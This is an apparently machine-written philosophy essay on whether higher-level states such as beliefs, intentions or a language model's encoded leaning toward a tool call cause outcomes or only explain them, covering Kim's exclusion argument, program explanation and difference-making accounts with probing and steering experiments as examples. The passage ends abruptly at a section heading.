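# Can higher-level states explain outcomes without being points of causal intervention?

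## Causes, explanations and interventions

People often explain an outcome by citing a higher-level state and leaving out the physical details. For example, they might say that the soup burned because the pan was too hot, or that a woman took an umbrella because she believed it would rain. Philosophers of mind and of science have long disagreed about whether such states cause outcomes or only help explain outcomes that the underlying physical details cause. The same disagreement now arises over language models, whose internal states researchers can read and alter.

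A recent experiment makes the question concrete. Some language models can call tools, which means that instead of answering directly, they output a request for other software to carry out, such as a web search. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) trained a simple classifier on the internal numbers of such models. Before a model had produced any visible reasoning, the classifier could usually predict whether it would call a tool. They describe what the classifier detects as an early-encoded decision, but accurate prediction alone doesn't show that it is one. It might be the decision, one of several causes of the call, or a by-product of whatever caused the call, as a falling barometer precedes a storm without causing it. Distinguishing these possibilities requires some terms, most of which are older than language models.

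### Higher-level states and their realizers

A higher-level state is a state described without its physical or computational detail. The temperature of a room is an example, because a reading of 20 degrees doesn't specify where any molecule is or how fast it moves. The realizer of a higher-level state is the particular lower-level state that makes it up on a given occasion, such as the actual positions and speeds of the molecules in the room. For mental states, philosophers usually explain this relation in terms of causal roles. On the leading view in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supervenience* (2005), a neural property realizes pain if it has the kinds of causes and effects that belong to pain.

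Many different arrangements of molecules can give a room the same temperature. This is multiple realization: different lower-level states can make up the same higher-level state on different occasions. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives the example of memory, which depends on the hippocampus in humans and on quite different structures called mushroom bodies in bees. Water, by contrast, is not multiply realized, because all water is H2O. There is still dispute about how common multiple realization is. When experimenters redirected ferrets' optic nerves to the auditory cortex, the animals could still see to some extent, which seemed to show that different brain structures could realize the same capacity. Sceptics answer that these ferrets saw much worse than normal ones, and that their auditory cortex had developed some of the anatomy of visual cortex.

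A higher-level state supervenes on a lower-level one when the higher-level state cannot differ unless something at the lower level differs. If a forger copies an El Greco molecule for molecule, her canvas must show the same shapes and colours as the original, because nobody can rearrange the colours without rearranging the pigment. The pattern of colours therefore supervenes on the physical make-up of the canvas. The price does not, because it also depends on who painted the picture, so the copy will not sell for the same amount as the original.

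Supervenience usually runs one way. Bennett (2025), in *Supervenience*, notes that physicalists require physical duplicates to be mental duplicates, yet many of them allow two people to feel the same pain with different electrochemical activity in their brains. She also warns against expecting much from the relation. The area of a circle and the length of its radius supervene on each other, but they cannot each fix the other. If a belief supervenes on brain activity, it cannot differ without a difference in that activity, but this leaves open whether the belief causes anything.

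### Setting a variable and observing it

A falling barometer predicts a storm because low atmospheric pressure produces both. The probability of a storm (Y) given a low barometer reading (X), P(Y | X = low), is therefore higher than the probability of a storm in general, P(Y). But pushing the needle down by hand doesn't make a storm more likely. The computer scientist Judea Pearl writes this as P(Y | do(X = low)) = P(Y), where the "do" operator shows that someone set the reading rather than just observing it.

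An intervention is a change that sets one variable directly and affects the outcome only through that variable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* gives a stricter definition from the philosophers James Woodward and Christopher Hitchcock, which has four conditions. Let I be the intervention, X the variable and Y the outcome.

- I alone fixes the value of X and overrides X's usual causes.
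- I does not affect Y by any path that bypasses X.
- Nothing that affects Y by a path bypassing X is also a cause of I.
- I leaves Y's other causes as they were, apart from those that lie on the path from X to Y.

Real experiments can break these rules without anyone noticing. Patients given a worthless drug may still recover because being treated has a placebo effect, which bypasses the drug itself. An experimenter who uses the atmospheric pressure to decide where to set a barometer needle breaks the rule about shared causes, and the needle will keep matching the weather even though a person now sets it.

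Interventionist theories hold, roughly, that X causes Y if some intervention on X would change Y. One controversial result is that a gardener's failure to water a plant counts as a cause of the plant's death, since watering it would have prevented the death. Other theories require a cause to pass energy or some other conserved quantity to its effect, so on those theories the gardener's omission causes nothing. This distinction between producing an effect and making a difference to it is important to the argument that follows.

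### Kim's exclusion argument

The philosopher Jaegwon Kim developed the best-known case against higher-level causes. He targeted nonreductive physicalism, the view that mental properties depend on physical ones without being identical to them. Both sides agree that events in the brain move the body, but they dispute which properties of those events are causally efficacious, meaning which properties the events have their effects because of. *Do Causal Powers Drain Away?* (Block, 2003) borrows an example of a singer who breaks a glass by shrieking "Peace and quiet". The glass breaks because of the sound's loudness and pitch, not its meaning. Kim worries that a belief, considered as a belief, is just as irrelevant to how the body moves.

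Kim's argument in *Physicalism, or Something Near Enough* (2005) rests on four premises. The first, irreducibility, is that no mental property is identical with a physical property, a claim supported largely by multiple realization. The second, supervenience, is that anything with mental properties also has physical properties that suffice for them. The third, closure, is that if a physical event has a cause at some time, it has a physical cause at that time. The fourth, exclusion, is that if an event has a sufficient cause at some time, nothing distinct from that cause also causes it at that time, unless the event is genuinely overdetermined. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mind and the Causal Exclusion Problem* illustrates overdetermination with a house fire that has two independent causes, a lit match falling into the garbage and lightning striking the roof at the same moment.

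Suppose now that Jennie's wanting a peach, M, causes her to form the intention to pick one up, M\*. Following the reconstruction by Marras and Yli-Vakkuri, in *The “Supervenience Argument”*, the reasoning goes like this:

1. M causes M\*. (This is the supposition under test.)
2. By Supervenience, M\* has a physical realizer on this occasion, P\*.
3. M can bring about M\* only by bringing about P\*, so M causes P\*.
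4. By Supervenience again, M has a physical realizer, P.
5. P suffices for M, and M causes P\*, so P also qualifies as a cause of P\*.
6. By Irreducibility, M and P are distinct.
7. M and P do not overdetermine P\* as the match and the lightning do, because they are not independent: P guarantees M.
8. By Exclusion, M and P cannot both be causes of P\*. Since P\* is physical, Closure favours P. So M does not cause P\*, which contradicts step 3.

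We must therefore reject the supposition and conclude that wanting a peach causes no intention. The same result follows for bodily movement if we start at step 3 and let P\* be the contraction of the muscles in Jennie's arm. Kim expressed the underlying thought by asking "what causal work is left" for the mental cause if the physical cause is already sufficient.

Several steps need more than the official premises. Steps 3 and 5 each rely on a principle that carries causation from a state to its realizer. Marras and Yli-Vakkuri accept these principles for the sake of argument. They mainly criticize an assumption about when two events are really one event, which they think comes close to assuming that nonreductive physicalism is false. They also observe that this version doesn't need Closure, since steps 5 to 7 and Exclusion already contradict step 3. The argument therefore depends mostly on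 Exclusion, and how plausible Exclusion is depends on what causation is. Kim takes causation to be production, in which one thing generates another, and he considers this stronger than mere dependence. Exclusion seems plausible for production, because an effect with one complete producer doesn't seem to need a second, but it is much less obvious that one difference-maker would exclude another.

Kim wrote about minds, but no step in his argument is specific to them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mental Causation* (2003) points out that the problem threatens any property with multiple physical realizers, which would include temperature, biological fitness and the states of a computer program. Block argues that if each level loses its causal powers to the level below, and physics has no lowest level, then nothing causes anything, and a tobacco company's lawyer could argue that cancer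 never killed anyone. He concludes that Exclusion is false. Others give up a different premise. Reductionists reject Irreducibility, dualists who believe that mind and body interact reject Closure, and epiphenomenalists accept that the mental has no effects.

The exclusion problem also has a version about explanation, which matters here because a state might explain an outcome without producing it. In *Exclusion Excluded*, Weslake (2024) presents the problem as a conflict between two causal explanations of one event, a complete one in physical terms and another in mental terms. Someone who gives up the claim that beliefs cause behaviour and says instead that beliefs causally explain it therefore faces the same problem, unless they can also explain how a causal explanation can cite something that plays no part in producing the outcome.

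### Three ways of not being a point of intervention

Calling a state "not a point of intervention" can mean three different things. This division is provisional and does not come from the works discussed above.

(a) It may be impossible to change the state without changing its realizer. For example, nobody can warm a room without changing how its molecules move. Supervenience guarantees this for higher-level states in general, so it cannot show that a particular state is causally idle unless temperature is idle too. It does create a problem for the definition of an intervention, which requires that changing the state not affect the outcome through a path that bypasses the state. If the realizer counts as a separate variable with its own path to the outcome, no change to the higher-level state can meet that requirement.

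(b) The state can be changed, and changing it would matter, but it shapes a process rather than starting it. When a singer's note shatters a thin glass, a thicker glass might have survived the same note, so the thinness is a cause by the interventionist test. But the glass had been just as thin for years without breaking, and it was the note that set off the shattering. The thinness explains why a mere sound could break the glass, although it is not the event that began the process.

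(c) The state can be changed and the outcome stays the same. For example, moving a barometer's needle does not change the weather, which suggests that the needle does not cause the weather. But an unchanged outcome is good evidence that a state has no causal role only if no other cause would have made up for the change. In the burning house, the lightning would have been enough without the match, but the match still helped to burn the house down.

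### Weights, activations, probes and steering

Experiments can help determine which of these descriptions fits a leaning inside a language model, but they are hard to follow without some idea of how such a network works.

A language model is a very large mathematical function that takes in text and gives a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Software picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the function again, so the answer appears one token at a time. For each input, the model computes numbers called activations using its weights, which are numbers set during training that stay the same across inputs.

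At each token position, the network holds a long list of numbers that a stack of layers updates in turn, so an activation is identified by its layer and position. Each position can draw on earlier positions but not later ones. Activations at the end of a prompt therefore cannot contain traces of text the model has not yet generated, which is why the timing of the tool-calling result is interesting. Reasoning models generate a chain of thought, text that works through the problem, before they answer or call a tool. Each generated token is fed back as input, so this text can be among the causes of what follows.

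A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to read one piece of information from activations. Esakkiraja and colleagues used logistic regression. If **x** is the list of activations at one layer and position, and **w** is a list of coefficients learned from examples, the probe's estimate of the probability of a tool call is

σ(**w** · **x**), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)),

and the probe predicts a call when the estimate reaches 0.5. They trained a separate probe for each combination of layer and position that they sampled. *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step* (2026) uses an even barer kind, a single matrix multiplied by the activations, and with it recovers the intermediate result of a two-step calculation before the model has given its final answer.

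The formula also shows multiple realization inside a network. A probe's output depends on **x** only through the single number **w** · **x**, and many different lists of activations give the same number. "Leaning towards a tool call", as the probe measures it, is a higher-level state, and each of those lists is a possible realizer. But training and reading a probe is only observation, so even a very accurate probe may be measuring something that indicates the outcome without causing it.

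To get beyond observation, researchers use steering, which means adding a chosen vector to the activations while the model runs. One common recipe takes the average activations over examples that ended in a tool call, μ₊, and over examples that did not, μ₋, and uses the difference:

**v** = μ₊ − μ₋,  **h**′ = **h** + α**v**.

Here **h** is the original activation, **h**′ is the altered one, and α sets how hard to push. A negative α pushes away from the call. We must also choose where to push. *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* (2025) extracts its vectors from the tokens in which a reasoning behaviour occurs and from the position just before them, and finds the largest effects in the middle layers.

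Steering is closer to pushing the needle by hand, but it does not automatically meet the four conditions. The vector **v** contains every average difference between the two groups of examples. If the prompts that led to tool calls were also longer, **v** will partly reflect length, and adding it could change the output through length rather than through the leaning. A sensible precaution is to add a vector of the same size in an unrelated direction and see whether the output changes just as often.

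*Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) includes a comparison of this sort for GPT-OSS 20B, an open reasoning model from OpenAI. On the Anachronisms dataset, a probe could predict the model's final answer before the chain of thought began, scoring above 0.9, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. But steering along the answer direction changed hardly any more answers than steering at right angles to it. This looks like a case of (c). The paper conjectures that training has made the final answers of such models depend more on the tokens of the chain of thought than on the answer the model leaned toward at the start. The steering vector may also have missed the part of the activations that the network uses, and failure along a single direction cannot rule that out.

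## Program explanation: states that ensure a cause is present

The philosophers Frank Jackson and Philip Pettit argued in *Program Explanation* (1990) that a causal explanation can cite a property that does not help produce the outcome, as long as that property ensures the presence of something that does. They took the name from computing. A payroll program ensures that a printer will print the right sums, although electrical events in the machine physically produce the printout. They thought that shapes, temperatures and beliefs often explain outcomes in the same way.

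### Relevance without efficacy

Their argument rests on three assumptions, one of which is that a causal explanation must point to a causally relevant property of whatever it cites. Suppose a short circuit burned down a warehouse and a newspaper reported the short circuit on its front page. It is then true that the event reported on the front page burned down the warehouse, but this doesn't explain the fire, because the newspaper's coverage had nothing to do with starting it.

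Jackson and Pettit also assume that a property can be relevant by being efficacious, like the loudness of the singer's note that broke the glass.

Their remaining assumption is a test for when a property is not efficacious. A property F plays no part in producing an effect E if there is some other property G for which all of the following hold:

1. F is efficacious in producing E only if G is.
2. F's presence does not help to produce G's presence, in the way that a burning fuse helps to produce an explosion.
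3. F's presence does not combine with G's presence to produce E, in the way that two people combine to push a car.

Conditions 2 and 3 keep ordinary causes from meeting all the conditions. A burning fuse brings down a wall only if the explosion does, so it meets condition 1. It fails condition 2 because it sets off the explosion.

In an example that goes back to Hilary Putnam, a rigid square peg with sides of 10 cm will not go through a round hole 10 cm across. The peg measures about 14 cm from corner to corner, so its corners overlap the board around the hole whichever way someone turns it. On any particular attempt, the solidity of the small pieces of wood pressing against the board stops the peg. The peg's squareness could help to stop it only if that solidity did. Squareness doesn't make the wood solid, and it doesn't add a second push to the one from the corners. Squareness therefore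 meets all three conditions, so it isn't efficacious.

Suppose we add a fourth assumption, that only efficacious properties are causally relevant. Then squareness cannot explain why the peg got stuck, and by similar reasoning wanting a peach cannot explain why Jennie reached for one. Most explanations outside fundamental physics would fail too. Jackson and Pettit think many of them are plainly good, so they reject the fourth assumption and keep the test.

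Someone could reasonably keep the fourth assumption and reject the test instead, because the test already contains something close to Kim's Exclusion premise. A philosopher might think that whenever the realizer of a belief moves someone's arm, the belief moves it too. She would then agree that the realizer is efficacious only if the belief is. Since the realizer does not cause the belief or combine with it as a second cause, the test would rule out both, leaving nothing to move the arm, and she would have good reason to reject the test. Jackson and Pettit avoid this result only because they already assume that the lower-level state is the efficacious one.

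### What the process leaves out

Jackson and Pettit contrast program explanations with process explanations, which cite the efficacious properties themselves. Suppose a glass flask cracks because the water inside it is boiling. The process explanation is that certain molecules struck the glass at a certain spot, hard enough to break the bonds there. The water's temperature, which didn't strike anything, made it practically certain that some molecules would hit the glass that hard somewhere.

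A person who has traced the crack to those particular molecules knows exactly what happened, but could still think it was a fluke and that the flask might have survived if the molecules had been moving in a slightly different direction. Someone who knows only that the water was boiling can't identify the molecules, but has reason to think that others would have cracked the flask if these had missed. The program explanation therefore gives information about how events could have gone differently and still led to the same outcome.

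Let G₁, G₂, G₃ and so on be the properties that could have produced E, and suppose that G₁ did. The process explanation is that G₁ was present and produced E. The program explanation is that F was present and that, with F in place, one of the other Gs would have produced E if G₁ had been absent. Neither explanation follows from the other, so a person can learn something from each.

The uranium example shows a simple way for a higher-level state to ensure that a cause is present. A lump of uranium gives off radiation because some of its atoms are decaying. The radiation comes from the decay of particular atoms. The general fact that some atoms are decaying guarantees that there are such atoms, just as the fact that someone is in the kitchen guarantees that a particular person is there. This general fact is not a further event that sets off the decay. It still matters to the explanation, because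 the decay of different atoms would have given off radiation too.

A glass breaks when someone knocks it because it is fragile, and its fragility ensures that it has some molecular structure that makes it break when knocked. Fragility differs from the other cases because a person who knows that the glass's structure made it break when knocked already knows that it was fragile. Being told that it was fragile also teaches her nothing new about how the history could have varied. A glass with a different structure would also have broken if that structure made it break when knocked, but this is true by definition. In the case of the uranium, by contrast, it is a fact of physics that any decaying atom would have been enough.

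Pettit came to a similar view about the elasticity of an eraser, as Macdonald and Macdonald report in *Beyond Program Explanation* (2007). Elasticity programs for the eraser's bending, but anyone who knows enough about its molecules can infer that it is elastic. Pettit therefore required that a programming property also be "significant" if it is to explain anything. Fragility can still inform someone who knows nothing about the glass's structure, since it suggests that the breakage was not entirely due to an unusually hard knock, but it adds nothing for someone who already has the process explanation.

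### Higher-level and higher-order properties

The difference between fragility and temperature led Bliss and Fernandez to a more general criticism in *Program explanation and higher-order properties*. They argue that program explanation can account for the autonomy of the special sciences (those other than fundamental physics) when explanations cite higher-level properties, but not for most explanations that cite higher-order properties. Roughly, a science is autonomous if its explanations are worth having even when a lower-level explanation is available.

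Macdonald and Macdonald also insist on keeping these apart. They use "higher-level" for properties that something has in virtue of having other properties, as a box is coloured in virtue of being red. A higher-order property is strictly a property of properties, but philosophers of mind often use the term for properties that can be defined only by referring to other properties in general. Solubility is one of their examples:

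x is soluble if and only if x has some property F such that anything with F dissolves when placed in water.

Fragility can be defined in the same way, with breaking when knocked in place of dissolving in water. Because the definition already mentions the effect, citing fragility explains little about why the glass broke. The criticism succeeds on this point, and it applies to any disposition we define by the effect we want it to explain.

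The criticism would be much more damaging if it also covered beliefs and desires. Functionalists, who define mental states by their causal roles, treat these as higher-order in the looser sense, and Jackson and Pettit designed their account largely for such states. But the role of a belief is much broader than that of fragility. Believing that it will rain leads a woman to take an umbrella only if she wants to stay dry, and the same belief might lead her to bring in the washing or cancel a picnic. Someone who cites the belief is therefore saying more than that she had something in her that makes people take umbrellas. The fact that beliefs and fragility are both higher-order isn't enough to show that explanations citing beliefs have the same fault.

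Macdonald and Macdonald set aside the peg and the flask because in neither example does a property program for its own realizer. The motion of all the molecules realizes the water's temperature, but only a few of those molecules cracked the glass. Similarly, the peg's solid corners do not realize its squareness. A belief is much more closely related to the brain state that realizes it. The two examples show that a property can be relevant without being efficacious, but they don't show that this is true of a state when its own realizer is the efficacious cause.

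### Which level does the work?

If only fundamental physical properties are efficacious, then nearly every explanation we give is a program explanation, including most of those in chemistry and neuroscience. Jackson and Pettit accept this, but they also allow a more relaxed use of their distinction, in which we choose a level and treat its properties as efficacious relative to the level above (Demeter 2002, *Causal Explanation in the Special Sciences*). Mental properties then count as efficacious relative to social ones, neurological properties relative to mental ones, and biochemical properties relative to neurological ones.

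Whether a belief produces an outcome or only programs for it depends on which explanation we compare it with. Suppose a bank run happens because depositors have lost confidence in the bank. The beliefs of individual depositors are efficacious relative to the bank's reputation, since they send people to withdraw their money. If we compare those beliefs with the depositors' neurons instead, they only program for the withdrawals.

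This helps with Block's worry that causal powers might drain away if physics has no lowest level. Even if the levels go down forever, there will always be a level that is efficacious relative to the one above it. But it also makes the account less clear about what is really happening. Pettit presents program explanation as an account of how higher-level and lower-level causes are objectively related, not just of how people find out about them. If the choice of level is a matter of convenience, we can't yet conclude that a belief is not efficacious at all just because it is not efficacious relative to neurons. That conclusion requires the absolute version of the distinction, and therefore some answer to Block.

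### Is it only information about causes?

In 1998 Kim wrote that program explanation "does not substantially differ" from his own earlier model of supervenient causation, and Jackson agreed. In Kim's model, one thing's having a property F is a supervenient cause of another thing's having F\* if lower-level properties G and G\* fix F and F\* respectively, and G causes G\*. The causal relation between F and F\* then depends entirely on the one between G and G\*. F has no causal power of its own, and citing it only gives information about the real, lower-level causes.

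Demeter argues that the two models are different, partly because Kim's needs a bottom level. If the causal relations at every level depended on those at a lower level, Kim's model would have no genuine causal relations for the rest to depend on. Program explanation doesn't need a bottom level because we can choose a level to start from.

His other reason concerns beliefs that depend partly on a person's surroundings. Two people could have the same internal physical make-up, but if one grew up around water and the other around a different liquid that looked and tasted the same, many philosophers would say their beliefs are about different liquids. Jackson and Pettit originally developed their account to explain how such beliefs could be relevant to behaviour. On Kim's model, what explains behaviour depends only on what is inside the person, so this problem doesn't arise.

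These differences mostly concern the background assumptions of the two models. A case that Macdonald and Macdonald discuss for another purpose distinguishes the models more directly. A window shatters when something weighing at least 5 lb hits it, and somebody throws a 7 lb rock at it. The rock's physical make-up fixes the fact that it weighs over 2 lb, and also causes the shattering. By Kim's definition, the rock's weighing over 2 lb is therefore a supervenient cause of the shattering. But it doesn't program for the shattering, because many rocks that weigh over 2 lb would have bounced off. Weighing over 5 lb does program for it. Kim's definition concerns only the lower-level cause that was actually present, while program explanation also requires that other possible lower-level causes would have had the same effect.

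So Kim was wrong to treat the models as the same. He was right that a programming property is not efficacious, but Jackson and Pettit had already said so. Whether "only information" is a fair description remains in dispute. The flask would have cracked even if those molecules had missed it, and that is a fact about the flask and the water that would be true even if nobody ever explained anything.

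A falling barometer also carries information about the cause of a storm, but program explanation should not count it as relevant. Pettit's definition in *The Common Mind* (1993) excludes it by requiring that the higher-order property non-causally ensure the presence of a producer, or make its presence more probable. Pressure causes the needle to move, whereas the connection between temperature and the motion of molecules isn't causal. The definition gives the right result here only if the idea of non-causal ensuring is clear enough to rely on.

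### Can "ensuring" answer the exclusion argument?

Critics doubt that it is. Some have argued that no way of spelling out the idea of programming can save irreducible mental properties from Kim's argument, because their physical realizers always "screen them off". A property P screens off another property M from an effect E if M makes no difference to the probability of E once we know that P is present:

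P(E | M and P) = P(E | P).

If P realizes M, then P guarantees M, so this equation always holds. If someone already knows the exact state of Jennie's brain, learning that she wanted a peach doesn't improve their prediction.

But screening off can also work in the other direction. Suppose that M could have been realized by P₁, P₂ or P₃, and that E is equally probable given each of them. Then once we know that M is present, learning which realizer it had makes no difference to the probability of E either:

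P(E | M and P₁) = P(E | M).

When the effect is the same for all realizers, M and its realizer screen each other off, so a critic cannot conclude from these probabilities alone that only the realizer is relevant. The critic also has to claim that the realizer produces the effect and M does not.

The more successful objection is that invariance isn't sufficient for causal relevance. On the most promising reading, a property is causally relevant if the effect would have been the same had the property been realized differently. The property of being square and painted green meets this condition, since every square peg painted green will get stuck, whatever wood or plastic it is made from, but the paint is irrelevant. To exclude such cases, the account needs a further rule against irrelevant additions, which the idea of ensuring doesn't supply.

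Invariance is not necessary either. Suppose a goalkeeper saves a penalty because she believes the ball is going to her left. A creature with the same belief but a much slower nervous system would have dived too late, yet the goalkeeper's belief still seems to explain the save. Pettit's 1993 version allows some exceptions, since he requires only that the lower-order properties, "or at least most of them", generally produce the effect in the circumstances. But it is hard to say what "most" means when the possible realizers include every kind of brain or machine that could have the belief. We could consider only human brains, but we would need a reason for drawing the line there.

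These examples show that invariance is at best a rough guide to which properties are relevant. Program explanation cannot refute the version of the exclusion argument about production. Jackson and Pettit give up the claim that beliefs are efficacious, so showing that beliefs produce behaviour requires a different reply. They do better against the version about explanation, where Kim's side has to show that a complete physical explanation leaves nothing for a mental one to add. The flask example shows how a complete account of what happened can omit a fact about what else would have led to the same result.

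### One instance of two properties

Macdonald and Macdonald object to the relation between the belief and the brain state. They read Pettit as saying that a mental property and its physical realizer have separate instances, and that the mental instance somehow ensures that the physical one is there. If one event ensures that a separate event occurs, they argue, the natural explanation is that it causes or helps to cause it. Jackson and Pettit would then have brought back the mental causation they wanted to avoid.

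Pettit says that beliefs are accompanied by suitable brain states because evolution, and perhaps culture, has designed intelligent creatures so that whatever realizes a given belief tends to produce appropriate behaviour. Macdonald and Macdonald reply that natural selection is itself a causal process, which works on the effects that properties have. This is true, but it doesn't show that a belief causally ensures the presence of a suitable brain state. Past selection could explain how creatures came to have brains of this kind even if the relation between a particular belief and its realizer at a later moment is non-causal.

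They propose instead that there is only one instance, which belongs to both properties. A red box is coloured just by being red; it doesn't have one instance of redness and another of colour. In the same way, they say, an event in someone's brain can be a case of thinking about Vienna just by being a neurochemical event of a certain kind. If the neurochemical event causes something, so does the thought, because they are the same event. On this view, there is no need to explain how one ensures the other, and the effect doesn't have two competing causes.

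This removes the puzzle about separate instances. The objection therefore succeeds against any version of program explanation that relies on separate instances, but not against the idea of ensuring itself, as the uranium example shows. The Macdonalds accept that one property can non-causally ensure that a thing has another when the two share an instance.

In *The Common Mind*, Pettit had already rejected an earlier version of Macdonald and Macdonald's proposal, complaining that it makes a belief relevant because it is a certain neural state, not because it has a certain content. Macdonald and Macdonald answer that he has confused efficacy with relevance. In their view, events are efficacious, while relevance concerns which properties of an event explain a given effect. The throwing of the 7 lb rock broke the window, and that same event was the throwing of a rock that weighed over 2 lb. But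 the rock's weighing over 2 lb does not help to explain the breakage.

Much of this disagreement comes from two uses of "efficacious". For Jackson and Pettit, a property is efficacious only if the effect occurs in virtue of it. The Macdonalds require only that an event with the property causes the effect, and by that standard the rock's weighing over 2 lb is as efficacious as its weighing over 5 lb. They recognize that efficacy in this sense isn't enough for an explanation, so they also require a relevant property to belong to a general pattern in nature, of the right kind for the effect in question. Pettit's complaint is therefore fair as far as efficacy goes, because identifying the belief with the brain event doesn't settle whether that event moved the arm because it was a belief. The extra conditions might settle it, but they play the same role in the Macdonalds' account that programming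 plays in Pettit's.

Their other objection is harder to answer. Pettit meant his account to be compatible with most theories of causation, but on some theories a programming property is a cause. If the water had not been boiling, the flask would not have cracked, so on a simple counterfactual theory the boiling caused the crack. Interventionism gives the same result if turning down the heat would have kept the flask from cracking. Someone who accepts either theory has no reason to say that temperature is relevant but not efficacious, unless efficacy means production in Kim's sense. The claim that programming properties are not efficacious therefore assumes that causation is production, so Pettit cannot make it and remain neutral between theories of causation.

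## Difference-making: when the higher-level state is the better cause

Jackson and Pettit gave up the claim that beliefs and intentions produce behaviour. Other philosophers think this concedes too much to Kim. They hold that a cause is whatever makes a difference to the effect, and that an intention often makes a difference to behaviour when the brain state that realizes it does not.

### The pigeon and the crimson target

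Suppose a pigeon trained to peck only at red things sees a crimson target and pecks. The target's being crimson was enough to make the pigeon peck, and anything crimson is red. By Kim's reasoning, the crimson should therefore exclude the redness as a cause. But saying that the pigeon pecked because the target was crimson suggests that it would have ignored a scarlet one, which is false.

Stephen Yablo, who devised this example, holds in *Superproportionality and Mind-Body Relations* that causes should be proportional to their effects. A proportional cause includes enough to bring about the effect and nothing the effect did not need. He makes this precise with a counterfactual version of screening off, on which x screens off y from an effect if the effect would still have occurred had x occurred without y. A cause is proportional if it screens off every more specific version of itself and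 is not screened off by any less specific version. The target's redness is proportional to the pecking because the pigeon would still have pecked if the target had been red but not crimson, and would not have pecked if it had been coloured but not red. Similarly, if someone in pain would still have winced had a different brain state realized the pain, the pain is a better candidate for the cause than the brain state.

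Yablo compares a cause only with more and less specific versions of itself. If it had to be compared with every other candidate, almost nothing would count as a cause. For example, pushing the first domino in a row would not count as causing the last one to fall, because the last would fall whenever the one before it did.

### A definition of difference-making

The philosophers List and Menzies, in *Non-Reductive Physicalism and the Limits of the Exclusion Principle* (2009), turn this idea into a definition. The presence of F makes a difference to the presence of G if and only if:

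1. in every relevantly similar situation where F is present, G is present too; and
2. in every relevantly similar situation where F is absent, G is absent too.

Suppose a drug cures an illness at any regular dose of 150 mg or more, and a patient recovers after taking exactly 150 mg. Taking at least 150 mg made the difference. Taking more than 50 mg did not, because a patient who takes 100 mg stays ill, which breaks condition 1. Taking exactly 150 mg did not either, because 200 mg would also have worked, which breaks condition 2.

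The definition depends on treating some other situations as relevantly similar to the actual one. On David Lewis's standard theory of counterfactuals, "if F were present, G would be present" is automatically true when both are in fact present, because no other situation is as similar to the actual one as it is to itself. "More than 50 mg" would then meet condition 1 just because this patient took more than 50 mg and recovered. List and Menzies avoid this by treating situations as equally similar if they differ only in ways that don't matter. We then have to decide which differences don't matter, and several of the objections below concern that choice.

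### An intention and its realizers

The main example comes from research by Richard Andersen and colleagues at Caltech, who recorded individual neurons in a brain region that encodes which target a monkey intends to reach for. A program used the neurons' average firing rates to predict which of eight targets the monkey would choose. It was right 67.5% of the time, compared with 12.5% for guessing. Very different sequences of firing can have the same average, so many different patterns can realize the same intention.

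Suppose that only two neural states, N1 and N2, can realize a monkey's intention to reach for a piece of fruit, and that both lead to the same movement. On this occasion the monkey is in N1.

| Situation | Intention | Neural state | Does the monkey reach? |
|---|---|---|---|
| What actually happens | Present | N1 | Yes |
| Same intention, other realizer | Present | N2 | Yes |
| No intention | Absent | Neither | No |

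The intention makes a difference to the movement, because the monkey reaches in both situations where it has the intention and does not reach in the one where it lacks it. N1 meets condition 1, because the monkey reaches when it is in N1, but fails condition 2, because in the middle row the monkey reaches without N1. So N1 is sufficient for the movement but does not make the difference to it. If causes are difference-makers, then Kim's Exclusion premise is false, because a higher-level state can be a cause even when a lower-level state is sufficient for the effect.

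Kim would answer that he meant production, and that producing an effect takes more than making a difference to it. List and Menzies reply that nobody has explained production well enough for his argument to rely on it. If producing an effect just means being reliably sufficient for it, then a man who takes a contraceptive pill produces his own failure to become pregnant. This example counts against treating production as sufficiency, but not against theories on which a cause must pass energy to its effect, since the pill passes on nothing relevant, while the firing neurons do help to set off the man's muscles when he moves. The survey *Proportionality in Causation, Part II* also points out that some versions of the exclusion argument need only the premise that N1 is sufficient. Showing that N1 makes no difference does not answer them unless we also have a reason to think that a sufficient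 state can't make the intention irrelevant.

The example shows that individual patterns of firing are too specific to be the difference-maker, but it doesn't show that the difference-maker is mental instead of neural. We could describe the monkey's neurons by their average firing rate instead of by a particular pattern such as N1. If a certain rate goes with the intention every time, it is present in the first two rows of the table and absent in the third, so it also passes the test. Yablo, following the philosopher W. V. Quine, suggests that for many mental states no manageable physical description covers exactly the right cases. For example, the ways a cat's brain could realize its wanting to get onto a particular roof may have nothing else in common. In the monkey's case, though, the firing rate seems to be such a description.

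### When exclusion runs downwards

People usually take exclusion to mean that a lower-level cause rules out a higher-level one. List and Menzies consider a revised principle, that a state and its realizer can never both make a difference to the same effect. If this principle is true, a higher-level state can also exclude its realizer, so N1 makes no difference to an effect when the intention it realizes does.

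Suppose that the intention makes a difference to the reaching. Whenever N1 is present, so is the intention, and the monkey reaches. N1 therefore meets condition 1 of the definition. When both N1 and the intention are absent, the monkey doesn't reach. When N1 is absent but another state realizes the intention, the monkey may or may not reach. So the intention excludes N1 exactly when the monkey still reaches in at least one relevantly similar situation where it has the intention without N1. List and Menzies call such a causal relation realization-insensitive.

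Now suppose the outcome is a specific movement, such as reaching with one particular grip, and the monkey makes it only in N1. In N2 it has the same intention but uses another grip. The intention then fails condition 1, while N1 meets both conditions, so the lower-level state is the difference-maker and excludes the intention as a cause. Similarly, if a pigeon had learned to peck only at crimson, the redness of the target would not explain why it pecked, because it would have ignored a scarlet target.

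Sometimes neither level excludes the other. In a laboratory that stocks only crimson and green cards, a card is red if and only if it is crimson. If no other cards are relevant, being red and being crimson both make a difference to whether the pigeon pecks. The revised principle therefore holds for some systems but not others, and we can't tell which just by thinking about what "cause" means.

List and Menzies expect most higher-level causal relations to be realization-insensitive, because people are reluctant to accept causal claims that depend on fragile details. They borrow Lewis's case of writing a letter that gets one candidate a job. The rival candidate moves to a distant city instead, marries there and has children, and one of her descendants eventually dies. Without the letter this descendant would never have existed, yet it seems wrong to say that the letter caused the death, since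 so many small changes would have broken the connection. By contrast, firing a large bullet at someone from close range would kill them under almost any circumstances. These cases are good evidence about which causal claims people find acceptable, but weaker evidence about how often real brains would produce the same behaviour after a change of realizer.

### Programmers and difference-makers

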